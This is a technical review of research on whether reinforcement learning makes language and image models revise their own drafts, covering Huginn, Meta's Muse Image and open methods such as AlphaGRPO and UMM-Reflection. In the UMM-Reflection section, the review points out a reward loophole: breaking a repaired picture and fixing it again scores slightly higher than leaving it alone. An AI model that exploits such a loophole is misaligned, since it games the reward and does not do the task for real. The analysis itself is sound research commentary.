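The control tests support the method. In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens. In two of those pairs, choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and replacing the trained directions with random ones made the models perform worse than their base models.

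The 76% figure needs qualification. On the two harder problem sets, steering recovered only about 50–60% of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Part of the base models' deficit may also come from simple faults, such as not finishing an answer properly, which a few directions could fix without adding any reasoning. The categories cover reasoning in general, so the figure does not measure how much of the gain came from revision. In one published example, though, steering led the base model to check an estimate, find it too low and reach the right answer.

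### Revision without reinforcement learning

Most language models pass each token through their layers once. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, repeats four of its layers many times before it writes each token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked the model's preferred answer to each of 260 four-choice questions across 30 repetitions.

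A case counted as backtracking if Huginn favoured one answer for at least three repetitions, then favoured another for at least three and ended with it. Asked what starfish are, for example, Huginn first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". Huginn backtracked in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches led to the right answer.

Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with backtracking. This is presumably a relative difference, because a gap of 34 percentage points would put accuracy in the other cases at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The cases with and without backtracking also involve different questions, so the difference does not show how much backtracking helped.

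In 72% of switches, the model abandoned the distractor (wrong option) most similar in meaning to the question. The other two distractors account for the remaining 28%, so the figures include no switches away from a right answer. Either there were none or the researchers left them out. If they left them out, we cannot calculate a damage rate (how often the model abandons a right answer). Because the figures cover only the three distractors, the chance level for the 72% should be a third, not the quarter given in the paper. Even so, the model clearly tended to abandon the most tempting wrong answer.

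*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes training Huginn to predict the next token in about 800 billion tokens of text, including some instruction data, and reports no reinforcement learning. Huginn therefore shows that a network can learn to reverse a preliminary answer without receiving an outcome reward.

But this is not self-refinement as defined here, because Huginn writes no draft and its prediction changes while it computes a single token. Engineers also built in the repetition. They varied the number of repetitions during training, which encouraged useful predictions at many depths and improvement from earlier passes to later ones.

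Other research on Huginn suggests that its internal revision is limited. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that it worked out 6 before 7 when given problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. Without written reasoning, it solved under 5% of GSM8K problems, even with 256 repetitions, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its steps. What the researchers found in the activations also depended on how they decoded them. The same activation could give digits with the model's own final layers and words such as "friendships" with a simpler method. Cui and Ye used the final layers, so this problem probably does not explain their result.

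### A new skill or better timing

The base-model results favour the view that reinforcement learning teaches a model more about when to revise than about how. But timing is a large part of self-correction, since badly timed revision can lower accuracy, as in the earlier derivation. A model that learns to tell its good drafts from its bad ones has arguably acquired a new skill, even if it could already write every sentence it uses to revise them.

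Venhoff and colleagues' method cannot show whether reinforcement learning taught the reasoning model to recognise a bad draft. The reasoning model still controls what the base model does and when, so the combined system would also use that ability if it had been learned.

Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning changes the network's internal organisation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracked attention heads during GRPO and found that heads became active, remained or dropped out according to their contribution to the reward. The final set was small and overlapped little with the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning. The pattern was more diffuse in Llama-3.2, and the researchers offer a hypothesis to explain why. A newly active head does not necessarily mean a new ability, since the checking heads in the Countdown model also played a role in its base model.

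A stronger test would probe one model at every stage from its base version through reinforcement learning, with no distillation. If the signal for correctness were present from the start and only its link to backtracking grew stronger, training would mainly have taught the model to act on what it already represented. If the signal became much more accurate on the same set of drafts, training would also have improved the model's ability to judge them.

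## Meta's report on Muse Image

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that write text. Meta made the most direct claim of emergence in an image generator when it launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026. Muse Image is the first image model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and it can search the web and run code as well as generate images. According to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*, it ranked second at launch to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of outputs.

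### How Muse Image revises a picture

Meta describes three ways in which the model improves a draft within its chain of thought. The model edits part of the picture when a small detail is off, generates a new picture when larger parts are wrong, or tries another tactic, such as using a tool to get facts right. Meta says this behaviour emerged during reinforcement learning rather than by design, "simply because self-refinement produced better images and therefore higher reward".

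The published example is a page for a glossy magazine that combines a fashion portrait with a mathematical proof. It has four steps:

1. The model finds three reference images.
2. It lays out a draft with the headline, the portrait and the steps of the proof.
3. It corrects a formula in which the division slash is missing, so that it reads S = n(n + 1) / 2, and checks the surrounding text.
4. It reviews the new image and finishes.

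The formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which for *n* = 4 is 4 × 5 / 2, or 10. Without the slash, a reader could take the 2 as another factor and get 40. Step 3 is therefore self-correction, while step 4 is reflection that apparently changed nothing.

The example reveals little about how the model found the error. Meta shows short progress notes, and in the last one the model asks the user what to adjust next, so some of the notes are meant for users and may only summarise the chain of thought. The notes go straight from laying out the page to correcting the formula. Muse Image may have spotted the missing slash by looking at its draft, but an instruction to check every formula could have produced the same notes.

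The wording of the notes is also a poor guide to revision. While making a poster scene, the model redraws a woman so that she looks at her phone instead of at a QR code, which seems to be another correction. But in a game with pictures of a cat at different ages, a note headed "Refining the portrait" introduces an older version of the cat rather than correcting an earlier picture. Counting the word "refining" would therefore be an unreliable way to measure revision, as counting "wait" is.

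### Meta's three results

Meta's main evidence is an internal ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Meta uses a chart of win rates to show that self-refinement improves the images. The accompanying text gives no figures, and Meta does not say who judged the images or how many they compared.

Even an exact win rate would leave out something important. If ties count as half a win,

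win rate = ½ + ½ × (share of images improved − share made worse)

Like the gain in accuracy for text models, the win rate combines repair and damage into one number. Suppose revision improves 14 images in 100, makes 6 worse and leaves 80 as good as before. If ties count as half a win, the version with revision wins 54% of the time. It would also win 54% of the time if revision improved 8 images and made none worse.

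The result also depends on how Meta turned self-refinement off. If it used the model's first draft, the comparison may overstate the benefit of revision, because training rewards a good first draft less when the model can revise it later. Training a second model that never revises would give a fairer comparison but take much more compute.

The second result concerns test-time compute, the computation a model uses while producing an output. When Meta raised the model's reasoning strength, its Elo score, a rating based on human preferences, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute:

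Elo ≈ *a* + *b* × log(compute)

Each doubling of compute therefore adds about the same number of points. On the usual Elo scale, a version that is *d* points ahead should win a share of comparisons equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400)). If each doubling added 20 points, for example, a version with twice the compute would beat the original 53% of the time. A version with 16 times the compute would be 80 points ahead and would beat the original 61% of the time.

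This is good evidence that extra work improves the images, but not that revision causes the improvement. At higher settings, Muse Image also writes more reasoning and calls more tools, so the curve could rise because planning prevents mistakes, because editing fixes them, or both.

In the third result, Meta compared this use of compute with best-of-N, which generates several images and keeps the best. Best-of-N helped at first, but extra images soon added little. Spending the same compute on "deliberate reasoning" scaled considerably better.

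Some flattening is inevitable. If image quality followed a bell curve and a perfect judge chose the best image, going from one image to two would raise its expected quality by 0.56 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 32 would raise it by 0.30. A curve that flattens sooner suggests the images shared the same faults or the judge often missed the best one. Meta does not describe the judge. Meta's "deliberate reasoning" also includes planning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of revision either.

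Even an advantage over best-of-N would not show where the self-refinement came from, because revision can also be efficient when designers have taught it. In *UniT* (2026), Chen, Ma and colleagues trained a model on examples of revision, and it matched best-of-N with 2.5 times less computation.

### Why reward could favour revising pictures

Meta's explanation fits the theory for text models, because complicated pictures give a model many errors to find and fix.

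If a model gets each of a poster's 60 details right 95% of the time, it would get all 60 right in about 4.6% of attempts, so best-of-N would need about 22 posters on average to produce a flawless one. But a typical draft would have only three faults, so a model that could find and fix each one without disturbing anything else would need about three edits. Real models miss faults and spoil good details, but editing would still be better than starting again even if they did both fairly often.

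Muse Image also had most of the necessary skills already, because it needs them to handle users' editing requests, such as changing a phone number on a sign or clearing the fog from a valley while leaving the rest of the picture alone. Adding a slash to its own draft is the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning would have had to teach it only to notice what needed editing and to act without a request.

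### The four questions applied to Muse Image

Meta's account implies that engineers did not impose the loop at run time, since the model chooses between an edit, a new image and a tool. But Meta does not publish the instructions it gives the model, which could include a request to check the result. *Muse Image*, by fal, a company that sells access to the model, describes "a loop rather than a single pass" in which the model reviews its output. That loop could be either learned or programmed. Runware, which also sells access, says that web search, image search and a shell for running commands are all on by default, so engineers supplied the tools, even if the model learned when to use them.

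**Did training show the model examples of revision?** Meta does not describe the data used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, or say whether there was a cold start. Its researchers knew how to teach revision by example. Most of the UniT team gave Meta Superintelligence Labs as an affiliation, and their paper appeared five months before Muse Image. *Planning Generated Images In Stages* reports that another Meta project fine-tuned the open model BAGEL on 62,000 examples to plan and revise images in stages. Neither project shows that Muse Image was trained on such examples, but both make it important to know whether Meta kept them out.

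Muse Image could also have seen examples of self-refinement indirectly, by learning to reason from a language model's chains of thought. It could have learned to check its work in text and then applied this to pictures. Meta says that Muse Image works with Muse Spark, its reasoning model for text, but doesn't say whether one helped train the other.

**Was revision rewarded directly?** According to Meta, revision received a higher reward only because the final images were better, which would make this an outcome reward. Meta doesn't give the reward formula or identify the verifier. A small penalty for each extra token would discourage needless revision, and a bonus for using tools might encourage one of the three forms of revision.

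Meta does not report whether Muse Image already revised its output before reinforcement learning, so the behaviour may have been rare at first and then become common, as reflection apparently did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Outsiders could examine DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, but Meta announced Muse Image as a feature of its apps and did not offer a version from before reinforcement learning.

Meta's statement is therefore direct testimony, from the people best placed to know, that the behaviour was undesigned, but not that it was new.

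Later publications do not appear to have filled these gaps. *AutoRef* (2026), a September paper about systems that generate images from several references, cites a Meta newsroom announcement for Muse Image rather than a technical report. The Decoder and SiliconANGLE's *Meta launches image generation model with coding, search capabilities* (2026) attribute the claim of emergence to Meta and add no evidence.

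### How other companies describe checking

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which is built on GPT Image 2, in April 2026. OpenAI called it its first image model with thinking capabilities, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reports that the model can also double-check its output.

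OpenAI writes in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) that thinking mode "adds reasoning and tool use" and draws on "our reasoning stack". This sounds more like a feature that engineers built than a habit that emerged, but it could be both, since a company can connect an image generator to a reasoning model that learned to check its work during earlier training. OpenAI does not say which part of the system starts the check or how that part learned to do so.

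OpenAI is more specific about safety. A separate model inspects each finished image and blocks those that break OpenAI's rules, so this check was plainly designed. OpenAI also trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts meant to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of thinking mode's images broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. OpenAI names this redirection of harmful requests and says that training produced it, but does not do the same for double-checking.

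OpenAI released a successor, ChatGPT Images 2.5, in September 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) does not mention self-checking, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the training data only in general terms.

Google's statements are similarly brief. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* credits the model with "state-of-the-art reasoning capabilities", and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image* lists thinking as a supported feature. Neither page explains where the reasoning came from. The software vendor MindStudio says the model makes up to two intermediate "thought images" before the final one, so it can detect and correct common problems. The limit of two looks like an engineer's decision, but the model could still have learned for itself what to do with those images.

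Tencent's account of HunyuanImage-3.0 is closer to Meta's because it also names reinforcement learning as a source of the model's reasoning. According to *Better Images Through Reasoning*, Tencent used several reinforcement learning methods to fine-tune the model to reason. Reasoning was therefore a goal of the training, and it mainly helps the model understand the prompt rather than correct a finished draft.

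Of the four companies, only Meta describes revision as emergent. This may be because the companies trained their models differently, or only because they chose to disclose different amounts about their training.

### How to test the claim

Meta's most useful disclosure would be how often the model revised its own drafts just before reinforcement learning. Meta could measure this by giving that checkpoint a large set of prompts, with the same tools and instructions, and counting the revisions. Finding none in 1,000 attempts would put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That would not prove the behaviour new, because in a training run as large as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million outputs, even a rate of 0.01% would supply about 530 revisions to reinforce.

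Meta could also publish the instructions used in training and the reward formula, search the fine-tuning data for drafts followed by corrections, and report the results. This would settle most of the first three questions without another training run.

Testing the explanation itself would take an experiment. Meta could train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, let both revise their images, and reward one for its final image and the other for its first draft. If revision spreads because it improves the rewarded image, it should become common only in the first copy, apart from chance drift. If it became equally common in both, something other than better final images would be responsible.

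An easier test would use planted errors, as researchers have done with text. Meta could take a correct draft, remove the slash from its formula and let the model continue from each version. A model that inspects its pictures should revise the damaged draft far more often than the intact one. Running the test at several points in training would show whether reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to notice faults or just made it revise more.

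Outsiders can test less, but they could still check whether revision helps. Runware lets customers switch off the search and shell tools, which would rule out those tools as the cause of better images. Where the interface shows intermediate drafts, blind raters could compare each draft with the final image and count improvements and declines separately.

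## Image models trained by reinforcement learning without example revisions

Outsiders cannot retrain Muse Image, but several teams have applied reinforcement learning to open image models and published their methods. Two of these methods, AlphaGRPO and Reason-Reflect-Refine, train a unified model to revise its own pictures without first fine-tuning it on example revisions. Both start from BAGEL, the open model that failed to detect the misplaced shadow in the scissors picture.

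### How reinforcement learning reaches an image generator

BAGEL, like many image generators, starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a few dozen small steps, a process called denoising. Normally only the starting noise is random, and the network's predictions determine every step after that. GRPO trains a model by making the choices that led to good outputs more likely, which it can't do when each step has only one possible result.

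Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding a little fresh noise at each step:

next picture = predicted next picture + noise level × random numbers

A correction to the prediction keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve around the prediction, so training can change how likely a given result is. Suppose the network predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel and the noise moves it to 0.53. Training shifts the prediction towards 0.53 if the finished picture has a positive advantage, and away from it if the advantage is negative. A single pixel provides very little information, but the shifts add up over many pixels, steps and pictures.

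With this method, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The model made one picture per prompt and never received it back as input, so a large gain from reinforcement learning does not imply self-refinement in image models either.

A unified model can write text before it draws. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, treat the words and the denoising steps as one sequence of decisions, with a single reward for the finished image:

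objective = text objective + λ × image objective

Both parts use the same advantage, so a good picture also reinforces the plan that led to it.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, also trained a model to write a plan and then draw one image. Their base model, Janus-Pro, builds images from tokens, patch by patch, so its samples vary without added noise. Given a prompt for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is, the trained model first identifies the flower as a tulip. Its score on WISE, a test of world knowledge in images, rose from 0.35 to 0.54. But the output ends with the image, so the model can't fix a misshapen tulip, and training has no revisions to reinforce.

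In some methods, "reflection" does not involve a written critique. In *Self-Reflective Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion-based Image Reasoning Generation* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model denoises a picture, adds noise back and denoises it again, with a reward for each round. Later rounds may improve the picture, but the model follows a fixed procedure that resembles a critique loop with the critique step left out.

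### AlphaGRPO: practice on the worst draft

Huang and colleagues based AlphaGRPO on the request that led BAGEL to find the shadow, in which they told it that the picture contained mistakes. Training works as follows:

1. BAGEL generates a group of images for a prompt, and a verifier scores them.
2. The image with the lowest score becomes the draft.
3. BAGEL makes 14 attempts to improve the draft, each consisting of a written diagnosis and a revised image.
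4. The verifier scores the revised images, and GRPO updates the model's diagnoses and denoising steps together.

The verifier's score comes from yes/no questions, which a language model prepares in advance. For "A blue ship moves through the sky", they include whether there is a ship and whether it is blue. Other questions concern quality, such as whether the hull has a plausible shape. A vision model answers each question, and its probability of "yes" relative to "no" becomes the score. The reward is then

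reward = √(average content score × average quality score)

With averages of 0.7 for content and 0.9 for quality, for example, the reward is √0.63, or about 0.79.

Specific questions can reveal differences that an overall score misses. Huang and colleagues generated two pictures in which a tree was supposed to hide part of a bench, but only one was correct. A vision model gave both an overall score of 0.848. When asked whether the tree partially hid the bench, it gave the incorrect picture 0.592 and the correct one 0.914.

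AlphaGRPO gives failed revisions the lowest reward in their group because GRPO compares the revised images only with each other, not with the draft. Suppose the draft scores 0.50 and there are four revisions:

| Score of revised image | Advantage without the rule | Reward under the rule | Advantage with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +1.38 | 0.70 | +1.73 |
| 0.48 | +0.38 | 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 0.30 | −0.43 | 0.10 | −0.58 |
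| 0.10 | −1.33 | 0.10 | −0.58 |

Without the rule, training would reinforce the second revision even though it damaged the picture. If every revision fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that draft. The rule had a modest effect, as removing it lowered the GenEval score from 84.2 to 83.7.

Using the worst image in the first group as the draft gives BAGEL plenty to fix, but it also makes improvement easy. If the group contains 14 images, a new image drawn from scratch would beat the worst of them 14 times out of 15. BAGEL could therefore often improve on the draft without identifying what was wrong with it. An accurate diagnosis may still help, since better revisions earn more, but the reward does not measure the diagnosis itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work check the diagnosis. Starting from the worst image also gives the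 model little practice in leaving a good image unchanged.

They tested both the trained model and the original BAGEL with and without revision at run time. TIIF-Bench measures how well an image follows its instructions.

| Model | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 75.2 | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| BAGEL with revision | 77.5 | 78.5 | 86.3 |
| AlphaGRPO | 79.1 | 79.5 | 84.2 |
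| AlphaGRPO with revision | 83.9 | 83.2 | 88.2 |

On GenEval, training hardly changed the first image's score, so almost all of the gain came from better revision. But revision already added 2.3 points before training, compared with 4.0 afterwards. The results on long prompts are better evidence that training taught the model to revise well, because revision slightly lowered the score before training and raised it by 3.7 points afterwards. On short prompts, the total gain of 8.7 points was split fairly evenly between better first images and better revision.

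These figures combine repair and damage. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for untrained BAGEL. In a similar loop, BAGEL repaired 27.6% of wrong images and damaged 3.6% of right ones.

AlphaGRPO's scores for lettering inside images were identical with and without revision, for both short and long prompts. Either the revisions never affected the lettering score, or the researchers did not apply revision to those prompts. The results therefore don't show that AlphaGRPO's revisions can correct lettering errors like the missing slash in Muse Image's formula.

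The trained model also became better at editing pictures for users, improving from 6.52 to 7.08 on the GEdit benchmark. Huang and colleagues say they did not train it on editing tasks. But the transfer is not very surprising, because revising a draft is a form of editing. A version trained only to plan and draw single images reached 6.85, so more than half of the gain did not require practice at revising.

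### Reason-Reflect-Refine: learning when to stop

AlphaGRPO's training assumes that a draft needs work. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding vs. Generation*, also trained BAGEL to recognise when it should stop. Their system, Reason-Reflect-Refine, has three stages:

- **Reason:** the model writes a detailed plan and draws a first image.
- **Reflect:** it compares the image with the prompt, then writes either an instruction for an edit or "No further edit needed".
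- **Refine:** it carries out the edit and returns to the Reflect stage.

The model can fail at either of the last two stages. In one example, the prompt asks for three donuts and the first image has four. The model detects the extra donut, but its first edit does not remove it, so it has to try again. In another, it adds missing words to a tennis ball, misspells one of them and stops.

The reward for reflecting and refining depends on the draft. If the draft is imperfect,

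reward = score of revised image − score of draft

If the draft has a perfect score, the model earns 1 for declaring that no edit is needed and 0 otherwise. The model also earns a reward for writing the reflection in the right format. About 20% of the drafts used in training were perfect, so the model practised keeping good images as well as fixing bad ones.

Subtracting the draft's score probably has no effect on training, although it looks like a bonus for improvement. The batch and group sizes suggest that all 16 attempts in a group revise the same draft, so the subtraction would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the advantages unchanged. For imperfect drafts, the reward would then be equivalent to one for the final image alone. The reward for stopping does affect training, because it penalises an unnecessary edit even if the image stays perfect.

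On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval, BAGEL scored 0.371. After training, it scored 0.593 with only the planning stage and 0.689 with the full system. So about 70% of the improvement came from planning and better first images, much as reinforcement learning on text mostly improved first answers. Revision raised the score for counting several kinds of object from 0.600 to 0.800, but the score for combinations of position and size fell from 0.600 to 0.575.

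Revision's exact contribution is unclear because Ye and colleagues report 0.593 for two different things. In one table it is the result for a version with only the planning stage, and in another it is the result for the full model when it stops after its first image. If the first description is correct, some of the extra 0.096 may come from better first images in the full model.

If the second is correct, we can compare revision before and after training. Untrained BAGEL scored 0.399 with a plan and 0.439 after three rounds of revision, a gain of 0.040. After training, the gain was 0.096, more than twice as large, even though the model had fewer wrong images to fix. The identity for repair and damage implies that the trained model repaired at least 24% of its wrong first images.

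The model left the first image unchanged for 45% of prompts, revised it once for 26%, twice for 14% and at least three times for 15%. If 59.3% of its first images were correct, it revised a correct first image for at least 14% of prompts, so it did not reliably stop when the image was correct. Each round of revision took 25 to 35 seconds on one processor, compared with 20 to 25 seconds for the plan and first image.

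Training did improve that judgement. On a test of whether images matched their prompts, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 73.4%, compared with 61.8% for the version with only the planning stage. The improvement was narrow, since training on counting prompts raised accuracy on counting from 62.7% to 71.3% but left accuracy on colours at 60.6%. Learning to revise therefore involved getting better at detecting certain faults, as well as learning when to use an existing skill. Because training also rewarded correct stopping, we cannot attribute this improvement to the reward for final image quality alone.

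A model can score high on the original GenEval without revising its images. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 with single images, and Reason-Reflect-Refine, which revises its images, later reached 0.96 from a stronger starting model. Both systems trained on prompts built from the benchmark's own templates. Revision may matter more on complicated prompts, where a single image is less likely to meet every requirement.

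### The difficulty of rewarding the whole process at once

Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rewarding complete sequences of planning, drawing and revising. The reward stayed much lower throughout training than when they trained the stages separately. They attribute this to noise in long sequences, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit.

Rewarding the final image can reinforce bad revisions. Suppose one attempt starts with a lucky draft that scores 0.9 and a revision lowers it to 0.8, while another starts at 0.3 and a revision raises it to 0.6. The first attempt earns the higher reward, so training reinforces its bad revision along with the lucky draft. Comparing different revisions of the same draft removes this problem.

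Meta's explanation for Muse Image depends on a reward for the final image, so the model's training may have faced the same difficulty. The BAGEL result shows that rewarding better images may do little to improve revision unless the designers make the comparisons fair. However, a single result does not show that training on whole sequences fails in general, and a company can reduce the noise by averaging over many more outputs.

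### The four questions applied to both systems

| Question | AlphaGRPO | Reason-Reflect-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Did engineers impose the loop at run time? | Yes, by asking the model to find mistakes and revise | Yes, through fixed stages, though the model could choose to stop |
| Did training show the model examples of revision? | Not before or during reinforcement learning | None in the published training procedure |
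| Did the reward pay for revising? | It scored the final image, but penalised revisions that failed to improve the draft | It scored improvement and correct stopping |
| Did the model already revise before reinforcement learning? | Yes, when prompted | Yes, when prompted |

Unlike Huang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues do not explicitly say that they skipped the cold start, but the training described in their appendix begins with BAGEL's own samples and includes no supervised fine-tuning for image generation. They did use supervised fine-tuning in a separate maze experiment, where the model first learned from random routes how a move changes the picture, so its omission for ordinary images seems deliberate.

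However, BAGEL could already edit images on request, so its earlier training almost certainly included before-and-after image pairs. Neither system shows how a model without such training would learn to revise.

The two systems support one part of Meta's account, that reinforcement learning can make an image model better at revising its pictures without demonstrations of revision. They do not show that a model would begin revising on its own, because the researchers asked for revisions from the start and adapted the reward to the task.

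The open models could not switch freely between writing and drawing, so researchers had little choice but to arrange the steps themselves. Jiang and colleagues had to insert a marker to make Janus-Pro start an image, and Fan and colleagues used an outside program to feed each of BAGEL's pictures back to it for inspection. A direct test of emergence would need a model that can choose, after its first image, whether to stop, write or draw again. Researchers could then reward only the final image and measure whether the model started to inspect and revise its drafts without being asked.

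## Image models shown example revisions first

Huang and colleagues left the cold start out of AlphaGRPO because they expected pretraining to have given BAGEL the basic skills. Other teams include one, first training an image model on finished examples of drafts, criticisms and corrections, and some then add reinforcement learning. Because these models learn from demonstrations, they are not evidence that revision can arise without them. But several teams tested their models after each stage, which helps separate the effects of imitation and reward.

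### Imitation alone

The *UniT* team made its demonstrations with a chain of existing models:

1. One model writes a prompt, and an image generator draws it.
2. Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, compares the picture with the prompt. If something is wrong, it explains the fault and writes an editing instruction.
3. An editing model carries out the instruction, and the new picture goes back to step 2 until Qwen3-VL accepts it.

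The team discarded sequences longer than eight rounds, edits that barely changed the picture, and sequences whose final image was worse than an earlier one. It then fine-tuned BAGEL to imitate the remaining sequences, about 12,000 in all. On OneIG-Bench, which tests how well images follow instructions, BAGEL's score rose from 0.764 to 0.843. When the demonstrations omitted the checking step, it reached only 0.812.

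*UniT* describes it as emergent that the trained model averaged 4.7 rounds at run time, when its demonstrations averaged 3.6. This is weak evidence of a new ability, because some demonstrations ran to eight rounds and harder test prompts alone could raise the average. Also, if the model tries to finish before using its allotted number of images, the run-time program blocks the ending and adds "Let's edit the image". If the 4.7 average includes chains extended in this way, engineers caused some of the extra length.

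Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaving Reasoning for Better Text-to-Image Generation*, also taught BAGEL by imitation, with a single round of revision. In their full demonstrations, BAGEL drew the first image, GPT-4o drew a better one, and another model explained how to turn the first into the second. The trained model scored 0.77 on WISE, the test of world knowledge in images, compared with 0.70 for BAGEL when it wrote a plan first.

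That gain came from better first images, and revision added nothing to it. The trained model's first images scored 0.79, slightly higher than the revised ones, and on two other benchmarks the scores before and after revision were almost identical. The first images probably improved in part because GPT-4o's pictures are good examples of drawing as well as of correction.

Three other models, used as automatic judges, preferred the revised images in 63.3% of comparisons on average. The researchers had aimed for finer detail and better textures, so the preference suggests that the training worked as intended. It also shows why Meta's win rates for Muse Image are hard to interpret, since a model can win comparisons by improving the look of its images without correcting any errors of content.

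### Janus-Pro-R1's "aha moments"

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Aha Moments via Reinforcement Learning*, followed imitation with GRPO. Their model, Janus-Pro-R1, started from the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro and first practised three tasks separately:

- drawing a picture from a prompt
- judging whether a picture matches its prompt, with reasons
- drawing a good picture after seeing failed ones and the reasons they failed

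The failed and successful pictures for a prompt were independent drawings. The model therefore learned to start again, not to edit a draft.

During reinforcement learning, it went through the whole process, drawing and judging until it accepted a picture or reached the limit. An outside model scored each picture from 0 to 1. With a limit of *T* pictures, of which the model draws *K*, the reward has two parts:

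image reward = sum of earlier scores + (*T* − *K* + 1) × final score

judgement reward = (*T* ÷ *K*) × sum of (1 − gap between score and verdict)

A verdict is 1 if the model accepts the picture and 0 if it rejects it. Suppose the limit is three. Accepting a first picture that scores 0.9 earns 5.4 in total. Rejecting a picture that scores 0.2 and then accepting one that scores 0.9 earns 4.55, whereas accepting the 0.2 picture earns only 1.2. This scheme favours getting the picture right the first time, but it also directly rewards accurate judgement.

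The table shows GenEval scores after each stage. The last column shows how often the model agreed with GenEval's checker about pictures from a smaller model.

| Stage | First image | After revision | Agreement with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| After imitation | 0.81 | 0.81 | 72.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.86 | 81.1% |

The model learned the steps of revision by imitation, but they didn't help, much as in Kumar and colleagues' early experiments with SCoRe. After reinforcement learning, revision raised the score by three points. Most of that gain might come from better judgement about when to try again, since a fresh drawing will sometimes succeed where the last one failed.

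Pan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for a square apple. Both versions of the model got the first picture wrong. The imitation version accepted it, but the version trained with reinforcement learning rejected it and drew one that fitted the request. They call such a correction an "aha moment". Unlike R1-Zero, Janus-Pro-R1 had already practised rejecting and redrawing pictures, and its reward included a score for its judgements.

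The same training failed with the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Its GenEval score fell from 0.73 to 0.71, even with revision. The researchers compared only two model sizes, but they conclude that the method needs a larger model, which fits DeepSeek's experience with text.

### How UMM-Reflection learns to revise

Fan and colleagues tested the stages much more thoroughly with UMM-Reflection, a version of BAGEL released in September 2026. For the demonstrations, GPT-5.5 acted as the critic, Qwen-Image drew the first pictures and Qwen-Image-Edit made the corrections. The 29,529 demonstrations were of three kinds:

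- 9,000 in which the first picture was already right and the critic stopped
- 8,645 in which one or two edits fixed a real failure
- 11,884 in which a complicated picture took shape over two or three planned stages

The researchers kept BAGEL out of this process so that it would not learn from its own failures. BAGEL therefore practised on other models' mistakes, which may differ from its own, a drawback familiar from SCoRe.

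An outside program runs the loop and feeds each picture back to BAGEL, which describes it and then outputs either an editing instruction or a statement that the picture is finished. BAGEL can make at most three edits.

Reinforcement learning uses the same loop. For each prompt, BAGEL draws one picture and then makes 16 separate attempts to improve it. All 16 start from the same picture, so none scores higher just because it began with a better one. As in AlphaGRPO, each attempt gets a single advantage for both its text and its pictures. Comparing 16 alternatives at each of the three rounds would have required 16³, or 4,096, attempts per picture.

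A verifier gives each picture a score of 1 if it passes GenEval's checks and less than 0.5 if it fails, with partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. The reward for an attempt is

reward = final score + 0.3 × total improvement + 0.3 × extra improvement − 0.5 × total damage − 0.5 if the model stops at a wrong picture

Total improvement adds up every rise in the score from one picture to the next, and total damage adds up every fall. Extra improvement is the total improvement minus the largest single rise, so an attempt earns it only if at least two edits help. Some examples show what the formula favours:

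| Scores of successive pictures | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | The first edit fixed the picture | 1.24 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1 | Two edits fixed it in stages | 1.30 |
| 0.2, 1, 0.4, 1 | The model fixed it, broke it and fixed it again | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | The model accepted a wrong picture | −0.30 |
| 1 | The model accepted a right picture | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Three edits left a right picture right | 1.00 |
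| 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | The first edit broke a right picture | 0.10 |

In the third row, breaking a repaired picture and fixing it again earns a slightly higher reward than leaving it alone, which is a loophole. The small gain is not worth the risk, though, because the reward would drop to 0.34 if the last edit failed to restore the picture.

The formula is closer to an outcome reward than it looks. Total improvement minus total damage always equals the final score minus the first score, and all 16 attempts share the same first score. Apart from the penalty for stopping too soon, the reward therefore ranks attempts by

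1.3 × final score + 0.3 × extra improvement − 0.2 × total damage

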